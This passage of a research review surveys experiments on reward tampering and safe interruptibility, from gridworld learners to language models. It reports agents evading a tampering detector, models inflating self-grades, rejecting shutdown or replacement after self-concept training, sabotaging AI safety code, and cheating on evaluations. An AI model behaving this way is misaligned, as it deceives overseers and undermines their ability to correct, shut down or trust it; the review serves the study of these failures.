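|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

The paper's main text reports 15 runs per algorithm and 100 million steps, while the appendix reports 10 runs and 10 million steps. The appendix also states that all runs of each algorithm ended with the same behaviour, but some Virtual Sarsa runs switched back and forth in the off-switch test, probably because of a fixed learning rate.

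No algorithm in the table does what its designers want in both tests. An algorithm that ignores modifications leaves the off switch alone but also ignores the damage from the whisky. A designer can get both results from Q-learning by logging the action the body took in the off-switch test and the action the program chose in the whisky test, where the stumbling then appears to be a fact about the world. The designer must know in advance which modifications the learner should respect and which it should avoid. This method also works only if a modification depends on what the policy does in the current situation, so it wouldn't help with the supervisor who runs simulations.

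The policy-gradient methods discussed with Turner's essay fit none of these descriptions. Langlois and Everitt tested one, REINFORCE, on a choice between actions with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, in an environment that favours whichever actions the policy makes less likely. Q-learning always chose the action with reward 1 and averaged a reward of −0.46. The evolution strategy learned to choose the worst action 65% of the time and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE split its choices almost evenly between the two better actions and averaged −0.54. Langlois and Everitt left the question of what REINFORCE converges to for future work. Orseau and Armstrong had also been unsure whether methods that search directly for a policy could easily be made safely interruptible.

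### The same grids with language models

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave text versions of these grids to four language models from 2025. The prompts specified which symbol represented the model and how it could move, but didn't mention goals, rewards or safety. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps in each environment, without any training on the environments.

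In the off-switch environment, Qwen3-235B-Thinking averaged 41.27 on the hidden safety score and −1.64 on the reward it observed. These averages are close to the 42 and −4 expected of a safely interruptible agent, which would always take the direct route and freeze about half the time. But according to its written reasoning, the model walked onto the freezing tile because it took the tile for an object to collect, and after the interruption it concluded that it must have picked the object up. GPT-4.1-mini averaged about −46 on both scores, close to the −50 for never reaching the goal, so its results show little about how it treats interruptions.

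Çağatan and Zhao report that all four models nearly solved the whisky environment, averaging between 43.8 and 47.9 against a stated maximum of about 45. However, an agent that drinks the whisky and then reaches the gold quickly can outscore one that walks around the flask. GPT-5-mini's average of 47.9 exceeds the stated maximum, so the score alone does not show that it avoided the flask.

These tests neither confirm nor refute the results for Q-learning and Sarsa, because the models weren't learning from reward as they played. Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models with reinforcement learning, but in four other environments.

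### Rotating learners between environments

A simulation can also let the learner act but change who collects the later reward, whereas an override changes who acts. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) used this as a safety measure in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*.

Krueger and colleagues considered systems that are meant to do well at the present task but can also make their future tasks easier. A news recommender, for example, should predict what its readers will click on, but it could also raise its accuracy by making readers more predictable or driving away the unpredictable ones. A learner that counts only its immediate reward has no incentive to do this, but Krueger and colleagues showed that a change to the training method can create that incentive.

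Their main test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous action:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point. A learner that always cooperates gets 0 per step, and one that always defects gets −½. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0, so the learner should ignore the next step and defect. Defection is the desired behaviour in this test, and cooperation represents improving one's future circumstances in a way the designers did not intend.

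REINFORCE passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and, at regular intervals, overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often cooperated, although each still learned with γ = 0. A learner that switches to defection gets ½ for one step and −½ at every step after that. A steady cooperator gets 0 at every step, so population-based training tends to replace the defector with a copy of the cooperator.

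The remedy, called context swapping, runs N learners in N copies of the environment and moves every learner to the next copy after each step. In the terms used for multi-slot agents, each copy is a slot, and the learners are programs that keep changing slots. A learner that cooperates still loses the half point, but the learner that takes its place gets the extra point at the next step, so selection favours defectors. N has to be larger than the number of steps between selections, so that selection happens before any learner returns to a copy it has improved.

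Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without population-based training, except in a population of ten with selection after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also worked in a second test, where a learner could make one number easier to predict by deliberately mispredicting another.

Q-learning could fail the prisoner's dilemma even without population-based training. In 10 of 30 runs with γ at 0, it cooperated most of the time, and the behaviour persisted in longer runs of 50,000 steps. A learner that repeats its actions usually defects after defecting, which pays −½, and cooperates after cooperating, which pays 0. Its table doesn't record the previous action, so the learner attributes the difference in reward to its present action. With context swapping, no run ended in mostly cooperative behaviour. Even without context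 swapping, Q-learning always learned to defect unless Krueger and colleagues gave it a false memory of a bad result from defecting and set the previous action to cooperation.

The remedy did not work in Krueger and colleagues' simulation of a news service, which had ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing readers an article increased their interest in similar ones, and how often they used the service depended on how much the top article interested them. Krueger and colleagues compared 20 recommenders with and without population-based training, which selected for accuracy every ten steps, and repeated the comparison 20 times. Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests more and altered the mix of readers faster. The extra change appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate.

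Context swapping did not noticeably reduce these changes when combined with population-based training. With 20 recommenders and ten steps between selections, there were enough copies for the rotation, so a shortage of copies was not the cause. Without population-based training, context swapping mainly made the recommenders learn less well.

Krueger and colleagues blame the differences that develop between the copies. All the copies start with the same readers, but a recommender that moves to a new copy soon meets readers whom other recommenders have influenced, and what worked in the last copy may not work there. Copies of the prisoner's dilemma can't become very different because each retains only the last action, but in the news service the changes accumulate, as they would among real readers.

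## Simulations in which the learner can alter its reward

None of the learners in the previous section could alter the signal that trained them. Some simulations of learners that can alter it fit the expectation that a learner will tamper exactly when tampering brings more reward than doing the task. In others, learners fail at a task even though doing it would bring them more reward.

### A reward with a ceiling

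In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents on two small grid puzzles. In DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it has to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. The agent sees only a 7-by-7 patch of tiles. It receives task reward only when it succeeds, and the amount is 1 − 0.9 × (steps used ÷ steps allowed). For example, success after 17 of 640 steps earns about 0.98.

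A beginner rarely succeeds, so Metoyer added a second reward modelled on drives such as hunger. The agent has three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that starts every episode at 0.5 and grows a little at each step. A new view lowers the first need by 0.1, while picking something up or opening a door reduces the matching need to zero. The "drive" combines the three:

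D = explore² + grasp² + open²

At each step the agent receives the fall in D, which is negative if its needs have grown.

In some runs, Metoyer also let the agent set all three needs to zero with an action that otherwise does nothing. Using this reset at the start of an episode gives a reward of 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. This is a form of input tampering because it changes the needs used to calculate the reward.

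However often the agent resets, it cannot collect more than 0.75 of this reward in an episode. When the rewards are added up, every D between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

D₀ is 0.75 and D_T cannot be negative, so the total is at most 0.75. If the needs grow by 1/160 per step, 80 idle steps after a reset bring them back to 0.5 and lower the agent's total by 0.75. The next reset only restores that amount. Discounting doesn't raise the 0.75 limit, because each intermediate D then counts slightly more as a loss than as a gain.

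An episode in which the agent fails the task is therefore worth at most 0.75, so any solution worth more than that beats any failure. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each puzzle and found that an agent that resets at the first step, takes the shortest path and perhaps resets again just before the goal earns at least 1.46 on every layout, even with discounting. Metoyer also computed the exact best policy for a smaller grid with simplified rewards. Under that policy, the agent resets once if the needs grow by 1/160 per step and twice if they grow by 1/40, and it reaches the goal in both cases. The resets add only 0.012 and 0.048, respectively, to what the agent could earn without them.

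These calculations assume that the agent can see the whole layout. Metoyer did not work out the best policy for an agent with the 7-by-7 view.

### What the learner did instead

Metoyer trained the agents for 2 million steps per run with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used policy-gradient method. A run counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes during the last tenth of training. Half of the DoorKey runs used normalisation, which rescales the learning signal within each batch of experience.

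| DoorKey runs | Solved without the reset | Solved with the reset |
|---|---|---|
| Growth 1/160, normalised | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Growth 1/160, not normalised | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Growth 1/40, normalised | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Growth 1/40, not normalised | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Total | 71 of 80 | 2 of 80 |

In KeyCorridor, the agents solved all 20 runs without the reset and none with it. Metoyer had expected them to solve six.

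The drive-based reward was useful as long as the agent could not reset it. With normalisation, PPO solved 11 of 20 DoorKey runs on the task reward alone. Adding the drive reward with slow-growing needs raised this to 20, but also letting the agent reset the drive reward lowered it to 1, fewer than with the task reward alone.

The failed agents reset on about 6% to 10% of steps when their needs grew slowly, and on 19% to 27% when their needs grew faster. An agent that chose among its seven actions at random would reset on 14.3% of steps. Otherwise their behaviour stayed close to random. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only 14% to 17% of them. When Metoyer replayed the trained DoorKey agents, they still collected 93% to 96% of the maximum drive reward. Metoyer therefore cautions against the summary "PPO learns to tamper". PPO fails to learn the task, and the rate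 of resetting adjusts to how fast the needs grow.

Metoyer's untested explanation is that random behaviour already includes enough resets to keep the needs low. The agent therefore collects most of the drive reward before it has learned anything, and these small, frequent rewards then compete with the rare reward for reaching the goal. The training logs are consistent with this. All but one of the 80 DoorKey agents with the reset reached the goal at some point, half of them within about 27,000 steps. Of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only 7 had begun to learn how to get there. Metoyer also suspects that normalisation makes the competition worse, but the runs without normalisation can't show whether it does, because PPO failed in those runs even with the task reward alone.

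Charging for each reset brought the task back. Metoyer tested this in DoorKey with slow-growing needs and normalisation:

| Charge per reset | Runs solved | Steps spent resetting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

On the smaller grid, the best policy does not reset if the charge per reset exceeds 0.0114. At a charge of 0.01, it resets once and solves the puzzle, whereas PPO reset about 27 times in a typical episode and failed. At 0.1, the charges for eight resets exceed the maximum total drive reward. The agents still learned more slowly at that charge than without the reset action. Metoyer tried no charges between 0.01 and 0.1, so the experiments do not show at what charge PPO recovers.

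The results did not support 9 of the 23 hypotheses. One of these was Metoyer's prediction that the agents would solve only 3 of 20 runs at a charge of 0.1. Metoyer had also expected refilling needs to make agents learn faster, normalisation to make them reset more, and agents to partly learn the task before losing it.

*Satisfied, Not Solving* is a single-author preprint that covers two small puzzles and one learning algorithm. The only evidence that the predictions came before the results is Metoyer's own records. Metoyer did the 200-layout check after all the experiments, and did not vary PPO's entropy bonus, which encourages random behaviour. The bonus could matter a great deal here because the failed agents end up nearly random.

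### Tampering that pays and tampering that is only learned

According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), tampering is the only rational choice for an agent that seriously tries to maximise reward, while a simple learner may merely associate high reward with the actions people wanted. The roles are almost reversed in DoorKey, where a perfect maximiser would reset once or twice and do the task, while the simple learner fails.

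This depends on how much of its reward the agent can alter. The reset affects only the drive reward, which has a ceiling, and the agent cannot alter the reward for reaching the goal. If one press also gave the goal reward, the agent would do best to abandon the task. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) studies such a case, in which a model's own grades can set its reward.

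The two kinds of failure need different remedies. If tampering is optimal, a better learner will find it more reliably, so the designers have to change the reward or how the agent learns from it. If tampering is suboptimal and a particular algorithm merely converges to it, a better learner may avoid it. A causal influence diagram can help with the first kind because it shows the agent's incentives, but it cannot predict which suboptimal policy PPO will converge to.

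Even without the reset, some agents in DoorKey learned another failure, which Metoyer calls farming. They repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again because each pick-up relieved a need. With normalisation, no agent farmed when needs grew by 1/160 per step, but 18 of 20 did at 1/30. At the fastest growth rate, the farmers' drive reward was still negative, averaging between −1.54 and −1.27 per episode, because their other two needs stayed almost at the maximum. At a growth rate of 1/40, 9 of 20 agents farmed with normalisation and none without it, although normalisation does not change which policy is best. In KeyCorridor, agents farmed early in training, but nearly all later stopped.

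A reward found by automatic search rather than made by hand can still fail when the learner has a shortcut. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, searched for drive-based rewards that helped PPO learn two puzzles. The chosen reward also helped on a harder version of KeyCorridor that the search had not used, raising average success over training from 0.4% with the task reward alone to 46%. But when Metoyer added a free reset to DoorKey, the number of solved runs fell from 20 to 4 out of 20. Average success fell to 14%, below the 29% that PPO achieved with the task reward alone.

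The ceiling on this reward was about 0.64. An agent that resets at once and reaches the goal in 20 steps earns about 1.6, so the best policy again solves the task. The search never included a reset, so it could not reject rewards that a reset could spoil. Metoyer recorded the predictions for this experiment in a public, timestamped repository before the search began, which removes one weakness of the earlier paper. The tampering test still covered only one puzzle and one searched reward.

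### Feedback stored in movable blocks

In other simulations, the agent gets far more reward by tampering than by doing the task. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) simulates three-dimensional rooms in which all feedback to the agent passes through physical objects, usually a pair of blocks. A program writes a number by sliding one block, and the agent receives the distance between the two blocks as its feedback. The agent can push, carry or throw either block. Moving the sliding block distorts only one reading, because the program repositions it at the next step, but moving the other block, which serves as the zero point, distorts every later reading.

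In the formal version, the agent asks a question k in situation s. The true answer is δ(s, k), but the agent observes c(s′, k, δ(s, k)), where s′ is the next situation and the function c describes any corruption. Kumar and colleagues keep this feedback separate from the true reward, which they use only to judge the agent afterwards. The agent's designer can choose what feedback to send, but cannot send it by a secure route.

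In the Unlock Door task, small apples are worth 1 point each. A large apple behind a door is worth 10 and ends the episode, and the agent has to stand on a sensor to open the door. The best way to do the task is to collect the small apples first. An ordinary reward-learning agent instead ignores the apples, goes straight to the blocks whose positions affect its feedback, and carries them to new places. This changes the feedback by far more than any apple could, so the agent is successfully maximising the reward it observes.

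Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) measured this behaviour in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. They counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback differed from the true feedback by more than 10 at any point. The ordinary agent tampered in 78% of episodes and earned an average true return of 1.0. An agent that securely received the true reward earned 14.8, but it still disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, although it had nothing to gain from doing so. The researchers acknowledge that they have no principled way to separate deliberate tampering from carelessness, so a tampering rate near 6% is the realistic target.

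Uesato and colleagues also tried to punish tampering. They trained a neural network to detect it, subtracted a penalty when the network flagged possible tampering, and ended the episode when the network put the probability above 50%. The network caught all tampering by a separate agent that had been trained without it. But tampering was still optimal for any agent that could avoid detection, and an agent trained against the network learned to evade it by going back and forth between the blocks, moving each a little at a time. That agent tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so without being detected.

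### Asking about one action and taking another

Uesato and colleagues changed the feedback in two steps. First, they replaced reward with approval, a supervisor's score for an action that already takes its long-term consequences into account. The agent then only needs to maximise its next score (γ = 0), so it has no reason to walk across the room to move a block. It still tampers if it happens to be next to one. For example, it might collect apples until its path brings it to a block, throw the block, and go back to the apples.

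The second step, called decoupling, removes the remaining incentive to tamper. At each time step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and receives approval feedback on the other, and the learning rule adjusts only the probability of the action that received feedback.

Suppose the agent can work, which the supervisor scores at 1, or push a block, which the supervisor scores at 0. Pushing adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives. An ordinary approval learner receives 1 after working and 10 after pushing, so it learns to push. If a decoupled learner currently chooses each action half the time, it receives:

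| Action carried out | Feedback when it asks about working | Feedback when it asks about pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 0 |
| Push | 11 | 10 |
| Average | 6 | 5 |

The push inflates the feedback on both questions by the same average amount, and working keeps its lead of 1 point.

The general argument uses the policy-gradient update, which multiplies the feedback by ∇log π(k | s). This is the direction in which to change the policy's parameters to make action k more likely. If c is now the amount that the executed action adds to the feedback, the average update is

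E[(δ(s, k) + c) · ∇log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) · ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c] · E[∇log π(k | s)]

The last term splits into two separate averages only because the agent drew the two actions independently. Its second factor is zero:

E[∇log π(k | s)] = Σ π(k | s) · ∇log π(k | s) = Σ ∇π(k | s) = ∇1 = 0, summed over actions k

The action probabilities always add up to 1, so no change to the parameters can raise their sum. That leaves the update the agent would have received if nobody had altered the feedback. In ordinary training, k is the action the agent carried out, so c depends on k and the term does not split.

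Tampering therefore changes individual updates but not their average. In the example, one update may use feedback of 11 when the real difference between the actions is 1, which could make learning noisier.

Uesato and colleagues compared the methods in the Unlock Door task. The approval scores came from a network they had trained with secure access to the true reward, and they did not design it to give tampering lower scores.

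| Learner | Episodes with tampering | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |

Approval alone produced most of the improvement over the ordinary agent, and decoupling then cut the remaining tampering by more than half. The policy-gradient version reached the same 6% as the agent with a secure reward. For most learners, these figures average only two training runs, although results varied little between runs except for the ordinary agent.

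Q-learning needs a correction because the learner requests feedback on some actions more often than others, and so updates their values more often. Without the correction, the decoupled Q-learner tampered in 19% of episodes instead of 12%. Uesato and colleagues also found that the uncorrected version can converge to a policy that tampers, even though both versions receive the same feedback. A designer therefore cannot tell what a learner will come to optimise from the feedback alone.

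The derivation assumes that the executed action adds the same amount to the feedback whichever action the agent asks about. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings. An action could raise the feedback only for questions about itself, as when an assistant persuades its user that persuasion is good. Suppose the push adds 10 only when the agent asks about pushing, and the agent pushes with probability p. Questions about pushing then return 10p on average, while questions about working return 1. The agent becomes more likely to push if p is above 0.1 and less likely if p is below it. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupling can still work if the agent is unlikely enough to choose such actions at each step, but they leave the proof to future work.

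Decoupling also fails if tampering replaces the feedback with a constant, because the agent then learns nothing about any action. The supervisor must also accurately score actions that the agent never carries out, including their long-term effects. This would be harder for a person than it was for the network in the experiment. The method only removes a reason to tamper, so if the supervisor fails to notice that a useful-looking action damages the feedback, the agent will still learn that action.

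### Refusing to learn from a suspicious reward

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, left the corrupted reward in place and screened what the learner could learn from it. They used four grid worlds and three simulated bodies, each with an existing or added way to collect false reward. In one grid, a switch makes rocks worth 10 points, while diamonds, the intended target, are worth 1. In another, a bucket makes every tomato plant look watered. A robot arm can get 50 extra points by keeping its tip in a small region for 15 frames.

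Standard learners exploited these flaws, which raised their observed reward. Opryshko and colleagues used DDQN, a neural-network form of Q-learning, in the grids and TD3, a related method for continuous movement, for the simulated bodies. Metoyer describes a similar simulation by Osei (2026), in which a deep Q-learner got almost the maximum reward from a cheap sensor without ever achieving the true objective. In all these cases, the behavior that maximizes the observed reward is bad, so a more competent learner would not help.

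Opryshko and colleagues' safeguard is a practical version of scoring the future by the present reward rule. The learner keeps two estimates: one of the reward for each action and one of the return that follows. When it meets a reward that its estimate did not predict, it takes these steps:

1. It makes two copies of itself and trains both for the same number of updates, one with the new experience and one without it.
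2. It predicts how each copy would behave and scores both with its present estimates.
3. It keeps the new experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other.

Suppose the learner presses the switch for the first time and receives 10 points for a rock. The copy that trains on this experience starts to collect rocks. Diamonds are still worth more under the present estimates, so that copy scores worse and the learner discards the experience. The learner would keep an experience of finding a shorter route to the diamonds.

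The copies need enough training to change their behaviour. In one grid, Opryshko and colleagues compared the policy before and after each single update, but this did not reliably prevent the exploit. By the time the policy changed, the learner's estimates already favoured the exploit.

Across ten runs in each of the seven tasks, the screened learners did about as well as learners trained on the true reward. A simpler method, which learns a reward estimate from safe data and never updates it, matched this result in five of the tasks, so screening made its clearest difference in the other two. Screening made training on the simulated bodies take 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

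Opryshko and colleagues proved that the test rejects any experience that would lower the true return by more than 2ε, if the learner's scores for both copies are within ε of their true returns. If the scores can be wrong by 3 points, the test could accept a loss of up to 6 points. The guarantee covers one decision at a time, so several accepted losses could add up.

Accurate scores depend on data that contain no tampering. For the grids, Opryshko and colleagues collected the data in versions without the exploit. In one grid, as few as 300 training steps on such data were enough, but without any, the screened learner exploited the flaw just as the standard one did. For the simulated bodies, data from random movement were enough because it rarely triggered the exploit. For the tomato grid, the researchers also had to supply a model of the environment that the bucket did not affect. The test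 will still accept an exploit if the learner's estimates already give it a high value, as might happen when a racing boat is rewarded for collecting boosts instead of finishing the course.

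## Experiments and observations with language models

In many of the simulations so far, researchers could work out the best policy and compare it with what the learner did. Nobody can do this for a large language model. The agent is also harder to locate, because developers run one trained network in many places at once.

### What a reward changes in a language model

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. The acting process is a single run of the model, meaning one conversation or one attempt at a task. A run's memory is the text it has read and written so far. Many runs can use the same weights at once without seeing each other's text.

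In reinforcement training, the model answers a prompt, a grader scores the answer, and the learning rule adjusts the weights. The grader may be a person, a program that tests code, or another model. A common version of the rule subtracts a running average from each score, so only better-than-usual answers become more likely. Suppose the average is 0.5 and two runs score 1 and 0.2. The rule scales the first run's update by +0.5 and the second's by −0.3, and applies both to the same weights. The two runs have usually ended by then, so neither gains or loses anything from its score. The updates slightly change the behavior of every run that starts afterwards, including runs on unrelated tasks.

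The warehouse robot's body held one program and collected one stream of reward. No single part of a language model does both. A run produces the actions but ends before its score has any effect, and the weights that remain afterward receive no observations. "The model's reward" could therefore mean the score of this run, the scores of all runs on these weights, or the scores of later models that developers train from them.

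Orseau's definitions don't determine which it is. An agent that counted only the reward that arrives during its own run would ignore a score that comes after the run ends. The copy-centred agent counts its direct copies, but a new run on the same weights is not a copy of an earlier run, because it starts without that run's memory.

A finished model normally receives no reward when people use it. An evaluation produces a score but normally doesn't change the model's weights, so if the model pursues a high score, that tendency must come from its earlier training or its instructions.

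### Which part a model calls itself

Published guidelines for language models mostly leave open what a model's "I" refers to. *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) reports that OpenAI's guidelines define the assistant only as the participant the user interacts with, and that Anthropic's treat the relationship between its model Claude and the underlying network as an open question. Hao and Ho tested five possible answers, including the model's lineage, for which they cite *The Artificial Self* (Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues, 2026).

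| Name | "I" refers to | "I" end when |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The exact trained numbers | No copy of those numbers exists anywhere |
| Instance | This running process and its context | The process stops, even if someone replays its context |
| Family | The series of models, including successors | The series has no members left |
| Goal | The objective | No system pursues it |
| Preference | The model's dispositions | Nothing has those dispositions |

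"Preference" is the closest of the five to what people call a model's character.

Hao and Ho wrote 100 questions about a model's identity, then had language models paraphrase them and write replies to fit each of the five definitions. This produced 1,200 short dialogues per definition. The dialogues describe what the model is and what would end it, but contain no wish to continue. Hao and Ho also used one of the language models to check every dialogue for preferences, intentions and value judgements. They then trained five open-weight models on each set of dialogues, producing 25 variants, and asked each variant to choose between options in hypothetical situations.

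In one set of situations, a maintainer proposes to end one thing permanently, such as the current weights or the current process, and keep everything else. Each kind of variant became more likely than the untrained model to reject the change that would end whatever it had learned to call "I". The rejection rate rose by 52 percentage points for Instance, 45 for Weights, 27 for Family, 24 for Preference and 8 for Goal. In 14 of the 20 combinations where the change would end something else, the variants became more willing to accept it, so the training didn't make them more protective in general.

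Hao and Ho then asked about duplicates. The table shows the average percentage of answers across the five models. In the replacement scenarios, the maintainer shuts down the current deployment, deletes its weights and hands its work to another deployment.

| Variant | Says an identical deployment is itself | Accepts an identical replacement | Accepts an unrelated replacement | Approves a copy of itself |
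|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Under 1 | 47 | 58 | 15 |
| Weights | 70 | 74 | 18 | 53 |
| Family | 39 | 74 | 28 | 42 |
| Goal | 80 | 95 | 52 | 43 |
| Preference | 83 | 84 | 13 | 45 |
| Instance | 0 | 11 | 5 | 24 |

The Weights variants usually accept the deletion of their weights here because the same numbers survive elsewhere. The Instance variants nearly always refuse, since their process ends either way. This split resembles the disagreement between contentists and locationists but does not quite match it, because the identical replacement already exists and Orseau's copy-centred agent would not count a program merely because it was identical.

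Hao and Ho consider the last column their most important result for safety, because a model that had learned only what it was came to favour copying itself. But most of the increase was not specific to a model's own copies, since approval for copying an unrelated deployment also rose, from 0% to between 13% and 29%. The Weights variants, for example, approved copies of themselves 38 points more often than the untrained models did and copies of unrelated deployments 29 points more often, so the preference for their own copies grew by only 9 points.

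The choices about successors changed more. Hao and Ho told each variant that it had built a more capable successor and could decide how to configure it. The untrained models made the successor follow its operator in 96% of answers. The Family, Goal and Preference variants did so in 41% to 46%, and made the successor a continuation of themselves about as often. The Weights and Instance variants, which use "I" for something a successor cannot carry on, still chose the operator about 85% of the time.

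These answers are stated preferences. The models had no tools and no access to their own weights, and a language model classified their choices. Hao and Ho trained each variant only once, so they cannot say how much the results would vary between training runs. The experiment shows that a description of the self can change a model's choices, but it doesn't reveal a boundary of the self that existed before training. The untrained models called an identical deployment "me" in under 1% of their answers, and they accepted an unrelated replacement slightly more readily than an identical one.

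The situations also didn't include any reward, so we can't tell from the answers which future rewards a model would count. A researcher could test this by varying the reward offered, as Orseau's copy-then-delete offer does, to see whether any amount would persuade an Instance variant to accept its own shutdown. Even then, the model might be reasoning about what such a character would accept, without any reward affecting its choice.

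### Models that grade their own work

Some training methods use a model's judgements of its own answers. If those judgements also set its reward, the model controls its reward without having to hack the system that computes it. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* gives a condition under which controlling the grade is a better strategy than doing the task.

Let reward lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that one action always sets the observed reward to 1, and that honest work earns at most r on average, where r is below 1. Then:

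Control the grade at every step: 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

Work honestly once, then do whatever is best: at most r + γ/(1 − γ)

The difference is at least 1 − r, whatever the discount factor. If the model's best honest work earns 0.2, it loses at least 0.8 with each honest step. The condition did not hold in Metoyer's DoorKey puzzle, where solving it earned more reward than resetting could.

Africa and Ting tested the prediction with two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, under three arrangements:

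| Arrangement | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An external score |
| Honest | Yes | An external score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The second arrangement is the important control for the third. Both use the same self-grading prompt, so any extra inflation in the third comes from the grade's effect on reward. The tasks were to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and reused 100 examples.

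The effect was largest for summaries. When Llama's own grades set its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the external score for its summaries stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 under external reward. Africa and Ting define inflation as the average self-grade minus the average external score. In the Selfgrade arrangement, inflation reached about 0.92 for summaries and 0.20 for film reviews.

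Self-graded summaries were already inflated by about 0.55 in the Honest arrangement, so control of the reward accounts for only about 0.37 of the 0.92. Some of the 0.55 may come from the external score, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. A good summary in different words would score badly, so an accurate self-grade would look inflated. In arithmetic and film reviews, where the right answer is clear, inflation in the Honest arrangement was almost zero or slightly negative.

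The learning rule can produce this result even in a model that has no representation of where its reward comes from. Suppose a model gives itself a grade of 0.9 half the time and 0.3 the other half. Its running average is 0.6, so the rule makes a grade of 0.9 more likely and a grade of 0.3 less likely. The same update covers the summary, so it also reinforces whatever the model wrote before a high grade. Nothing in the third arrangement favours better summaries. The experiment therefore shows that models obtain unearned reward, but not whether they aim at it.

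Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suspect that more capable models might try to influence what developers do with them by inflating their grades, even when the grades do not affect reward. Their experiment could not detect this motive.

### From gaming the task to changing the reward

The best-known early experiment on tampering by a language model is now mainly of historical interest, because the model is long out of date. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) describes training a model on a series of tasks that it could game, from flattery to changing a checklist. The model was then given the chance to edit the code that computed its reward, which it had never practised. It did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%. A model without the earlier training never did so in 100,000 trials. Turner cites this experiment as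 evidence against reward optimisation. It shows that a habit of gaming can spread to tampering, but the spread was very weak even after training that led towards it.

Researchers at Anthropic used more realistic tasks in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025). They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks they knew to be exploitable, taken from Anthropic's production training. After the model learned to cheat on these tasks, it also behaved worse in unrelated situations. When they asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code about 12% of the time.

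As a control, some training runs in this experiment included a statement in the prompt that exploiting the tests was acceptable. The model still cheated and collected the reward, but its wider bad behaviour fell by 75% to 90%. Models rewarded for the same kind of cheating therefore developed quite different tendencies, so how often a model cheats in training does not show what else it has learned from cheating.

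In other experiments, researchers give the model access to its own evaluator. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a set-up in which a model can write to the environment that tests its code, and so get high scores for wrong solutions. The set-up is meant to make reward hacking easy to observe during training. As the paper acknowledges, production systems don't typically give a model this access, and withholding it would be simpler than correcting the model afterwards. Such experiments can show what a model learns when it is able to tamper, but not how often models find an opportunity to do so in ordinary training.

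A model can also distort its training without gaining more reward. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) concerns training on human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and a second model learns to predict their preferences. If the model's best answers also happen to praise a certain brand, people who choose those answers choose the praise too, and further training strengthens it. The paper argues that this can happen without corrupted data and even if the model is unaware of being trained, so it distinguishes the problem from reward tampering, where the purpose is to obtain more reward. A model that did this deliberately would fit the possibility Turner quotes from Pope, that an agent might influence the reward channel to control its own values.

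### An evaluation that depends on how cheating counts

Models in public use also obtain scores they haven't earned. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks in June 2026. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

It counts as cheating any attempt to improve the result by exploiting faults in the evaluation or by using a strategy that the task forbids. In some cases, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about hidden tests or about the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts:

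| How METR scores a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
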